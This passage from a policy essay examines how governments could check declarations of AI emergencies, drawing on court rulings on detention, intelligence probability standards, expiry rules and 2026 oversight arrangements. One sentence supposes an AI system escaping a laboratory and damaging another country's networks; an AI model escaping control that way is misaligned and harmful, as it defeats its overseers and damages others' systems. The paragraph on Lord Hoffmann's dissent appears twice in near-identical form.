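Sabotage is harder to check beforehand, because presenting the evidence could warn the target. Buchanan and Keohane make a later proposal that suits it better in *Toward a Drone Accountability Regime*. Under their informal arrangement for drone strikes, states would specify their decision procedures in advance and publicly justify particular strikes afterwards, and an ombudsperson could investigate and publicize abuses.

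Before a sabotage operation, a government could write down its evidence, its estimate for each link in its argument and what it expects to happen if it does nothing. It would give the sealed record to a few legislators or judges with security clearance, who would open it on a fixed date. This would stop officials from improving their reasons later. The record would not show what the rival would have done without the sabotage, and a government that wanted to keep the operation secret would resist publishing anything.

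### What courts have decided

Courts have reviewed declared emergencies for decades, mostly in cases about detention without trial. Under Article 15 of the European Convention on Human Rights, a state may suspend some of its obligations in a "public emergency threatening the life of the nation", but only as far as the situation strictly requires. Judges therefore have to decide whether there is an emergency and whether it requires the measure. They have treated these two questions very differently.

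In *Lawless v Ireland* (1961), the European Court of Human Rights heard the case of a man Ireland had held without trial for five months in 1957 on suspicion of links to the Irish Republican Army. The court accepted that there was an emergency because a secret army was operating in Ireland and attacking across the border, and its violence had been increasing, even though public institutions were still working more or less normally.

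The court then considered whether ordinary law could have dealt with the danger. It found that criminal trials had failed because the IRA frightened witnesses and did most of its fighting outside the country, and that closing the border would have caused far more hardship. The court also gave weight to the safeguards. Parliament could cancel the emergency at any time, a commission with two judges among its three members could order a release, and the government had promised to free anyone who undertook to obey the law. Lawless gave that undertaking in December 1957 and was released.

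After September 11, Britain gave itself the power to detain foreign terrorist suspects indefinitely if it could not deport them. Nine suspects challenged this power in the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court. The case, *A and others v. Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2004), is usually called the Belmarsh case after the London prison. According to Law Gazette's *The incompatibility of indefinite detention*, both sides agreed that the government's order had to pass the tests in Article 15.

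The detainees argued that ministers had admitted they had no evidence of a specific threat, and that none of the other 44 countries in the Council of Europe had suspended the right to liberty. The second argument resembles Dipert's. A committee of senior politicians had already called Britain's position "puzzling", because other countries also faced serious threats. The government replied that Britain was a more prominent enemy of al-Qaeda, and that each country must judge its own danger.

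The judges upheld the finding of an emergency by eight votes to one, though *A. and Others v. the United Kingdom* records that two of the eight did so with considerable hesitation. Lord Bingham gave great weight to ministers' judgment because it was a political prediction about what people around the world might do. He thought that if ministers had to risk a mistake, they were right to risk being too cautious. He added that a prediction can be reasonable even if the predicted event doesn't happen.

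Lord Hoffmann dissented. *Threat to life of nation* (2019), a legal blog post, reproduces his opinion on what "life of the nation" means. He accepted that there was credible evidence of terrorist plots but denied that even successful attacks would threaten the life of the nation. An official who accepts that a rival will have its system within a year could similarly deny that the system would be decisive.

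In the 2004 Belmarsh case, Lord Hoffmann accepted that there was credible evidence of terrorist plots but denied that even successful attacks would threaten the life of the nation. An official could similarly accept that a rival will have its AI system within a year but deny that the system would be decisive.

The government lost on the measure itself, with seven of the nine judges holding that the detention power was incompatible with the Convention. The power applied only to foreigners, although some British citizens posed the same kind of threat, and it let foreign suspects go free if they left the country. Two detainees had done so, one of them going to France, and it was hard to see why men considered too dangerous to be free in Britain could safely be free abroad.

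| Case | Was there an emergency? | Was the measure required? |
|---|---|---|
| *Lawless v Ireland* (1961) | Yes | Yes, because ordinary law had failed and there were safeguards |
| *Greek Case* (1969) | No, according to the European Commission of Human Rights | The claim had already failed |
| Belmarsh (2004) | Yes, by eight to one | No, because the power did not match the threat |

Reviewers sometimes reject the emergency itself, as the commission did in the Greek case. It said that the danger must be actual or imminent, which would be a serious obstacle for a government worried about an unfinished AI. In the Belmarsh case, the government argued that an attack could count as imminent if it might come without warning from a group that had already shown it was able and willing to carry one out. A rival that has never had a decisive AI has not shown that it is able or willing to attack with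 one.

Judges could check whether a measure fits an AI emergency without settling how close the rival is. If a government suspended safety rules to win a race for military AI, but also suspended them for companies making shopping assistants, a court could see the mismatch without reading any intelligence reports. The House of Lords did not read the secret evidence about al-Qaeda because the government chose not to show it to them, but a specialist tribunal had read it. Such a tribunal is probably the best available way to test secret evidence, provided someone with security clearance argues against the government.

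Court review has limits. The Belmarsh ruling did not itself free the detainees, and most of those still held stayed locked up until March 2005, when Parliament replaced the detention power with restrictions such as curfews. Courts also rarely rule on attacks abroad, so they are more useful for checking measures at home. In 1952, during the Korean War, the US Supreme Court held that President Truman lacked the authority to seize the country's steel mills, whatever the urgency, and ended his control of them less than two months after it began. A government that commandeered AI companies without clear legal authority could face the same result.

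### Procedures inside government

Much of the checking has to happen before a case reaches any court. American intelligence analysts already work under Intelligence Community Directive 203, which sets standards for their reports, such as describing the quality of sources, separating evidence from assumptions and considering alternative explanations. It also defines phrases by ranges of probability, so that "very unlikely" means 5 to 20 per cent, "unlikely" 20 to 45 per cent, and "roughly even chance" 45 to 55 per cent.

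These ranges are too wide for some decisions. In the running example, the credence in the threat is 0.075 and the dangerous attack breaks even at 0.10, but "very unlikely" covers both. The problem grows when officials multiply the probabilities of several links. If analysts call (a) unlikely and give (b) and (c) roughly even chances, the probability of the threat could be anywhere from about 0.04 to 0.14. Officials should therefore ask analysts for the numbers behind the phrases.

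The directive keeps probability separate from confidence, which reflects how good the evidence and reasoning are. An analyst might give the threat a probability of 0.39 with low confidence because the estimate rests on one informant. Low confidence usually means that another report could change the estimate a lot, so it is a reason to look for one. An analyst can still give a dishonest number, and a minister can still quote the estimate and leave out the confidence.

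A government can also ask an independent team to argue the opposite case. How much this helps depends on who is on the team and what they are told to oppose. In 1976 the CIA let a panel of outside experts, known as Team B, challenge its estimates of the Soviet Union. Most of them already thought the agency was too complacent. When they found no evidence that the Soviets had deployed a new way to detect submarines without relying on sound, they suggested that the Soviets might have deployed it anyway.

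In an AI emergency, the team should look for the best innocent explanation of the evidence, because the harm would come from the alarm. If everyone knows the team has orders to disagree, its disagreement is not evidence either way (its likelihood ratio is 1), and only its arguments count. Its view would be more informative if the team received the original reports and gave its own estimate before seeing the agency's.

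### Ending an emergency

Officials who declare an emergency should also say what would end it. Each link suggests a condition:

- (a) The rival's new data centres stay empty, or its project misses a date that the alarm depended on.
- (b) Other countries build comparable systems, or tests show that defences hold.
- (c) The rival accepts inspections that would reveal preparations for an attack.
- (d) The rival moves or protects its work, so that the measure can no longer succeed.

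When the last condition is met, the measure is no longer justified, even if the danger remains. This condition is easy to forget because a government that has prepared an operation may still want to carry it out after it has stopped making sense.

The conditions should be specific enough that evidence could show they are not met. Suppose the government declares an emergency at a credence of 0.39 and orders another independent inquiry of the same quality. If that inquiry finds nothing, the credence falls to about 0.13, still above the 0.10 needed for the dangerous attack. If a third also finds nothing, it falls to about 0.03. The government could announce in advance that two such results in a row would end the emergency. Without that commitment, it could call each negative result inconclusive, with some justification.

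Automatic expiry guards against an emergency that continues only because nobody gets round to ending it. Britain's detention power would lapse unless Parliament renewed it, and the law set a final expiry date in November 2006. A committee also had to review the whole act within two years. Despite these safeguards, Parliament renewed the power in 2003 and 2004, and change came only when judges forced it.

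American law has a weaker check, because a national emergency ends after a year unless the president renews it, so the same office declares the emergency and decides whether to keep it. Presidents have renewed the emergency over Iran every year since 1979. Expiry works better if a different body has to vote for renewal and the government has to present its evidence again, including anything that has turned out to be false. The emergency should also be short compared with the time officials say remains before the threat arrives. If they say the rival is a year away, a two-year emergency would outlast its justification.

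Finally, a government can start with measures it can undo. It can delay a shipment of chips before destroying any, or lock a rival's data with a key it could later hand over. Such measures make a false alarm easier to correct, and Lawless's release shows that even a harsh measure can include a way to end it. But a government can undo only its own acts. If the rival has responded to a delayed shipment with a crash programme, releasing the chips won't stop that programme. Restoring suspended safety rules won't remove a dangerous model that a company trained while they were suspended.

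### The arrangements of 2026

Better evidence from the rival would make all these checks easier. In September 2026 the United States announced a channel with China for AI incidents and a regular dialogue, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. The channel could prevent some false alarms. If an AI system escaped from a Chinese laboratory and damaged American networks, Beijing could quickly say it was an accident. But a government that had ordered the attack would say the same, so the message would be useful evidence only if it came with records that American experts could check. A channel for incidents also does not by itself show how far an unfinished project has got.

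Outside auditing is closer to what officials need, but so far it applies to American companies rather than to the rival's AI that Washington would have to judge. The Associated Press article *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* describes a voluntary accord that six American technology companies signed with President Trump the same month. The accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee.

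Americans could learn from such audits, or from the outside evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to admit, whether their own developers are careful. The results could even reassure China, if Chinese officials saw them and trusted the auditors. But these audits don't cover Chinese laboratories, and a secret government project in either country could escape them. An auditor's report could change the credence in (a) only if the rival's developers also admitted the auditor and the audit measured what their unreleased systems can do.
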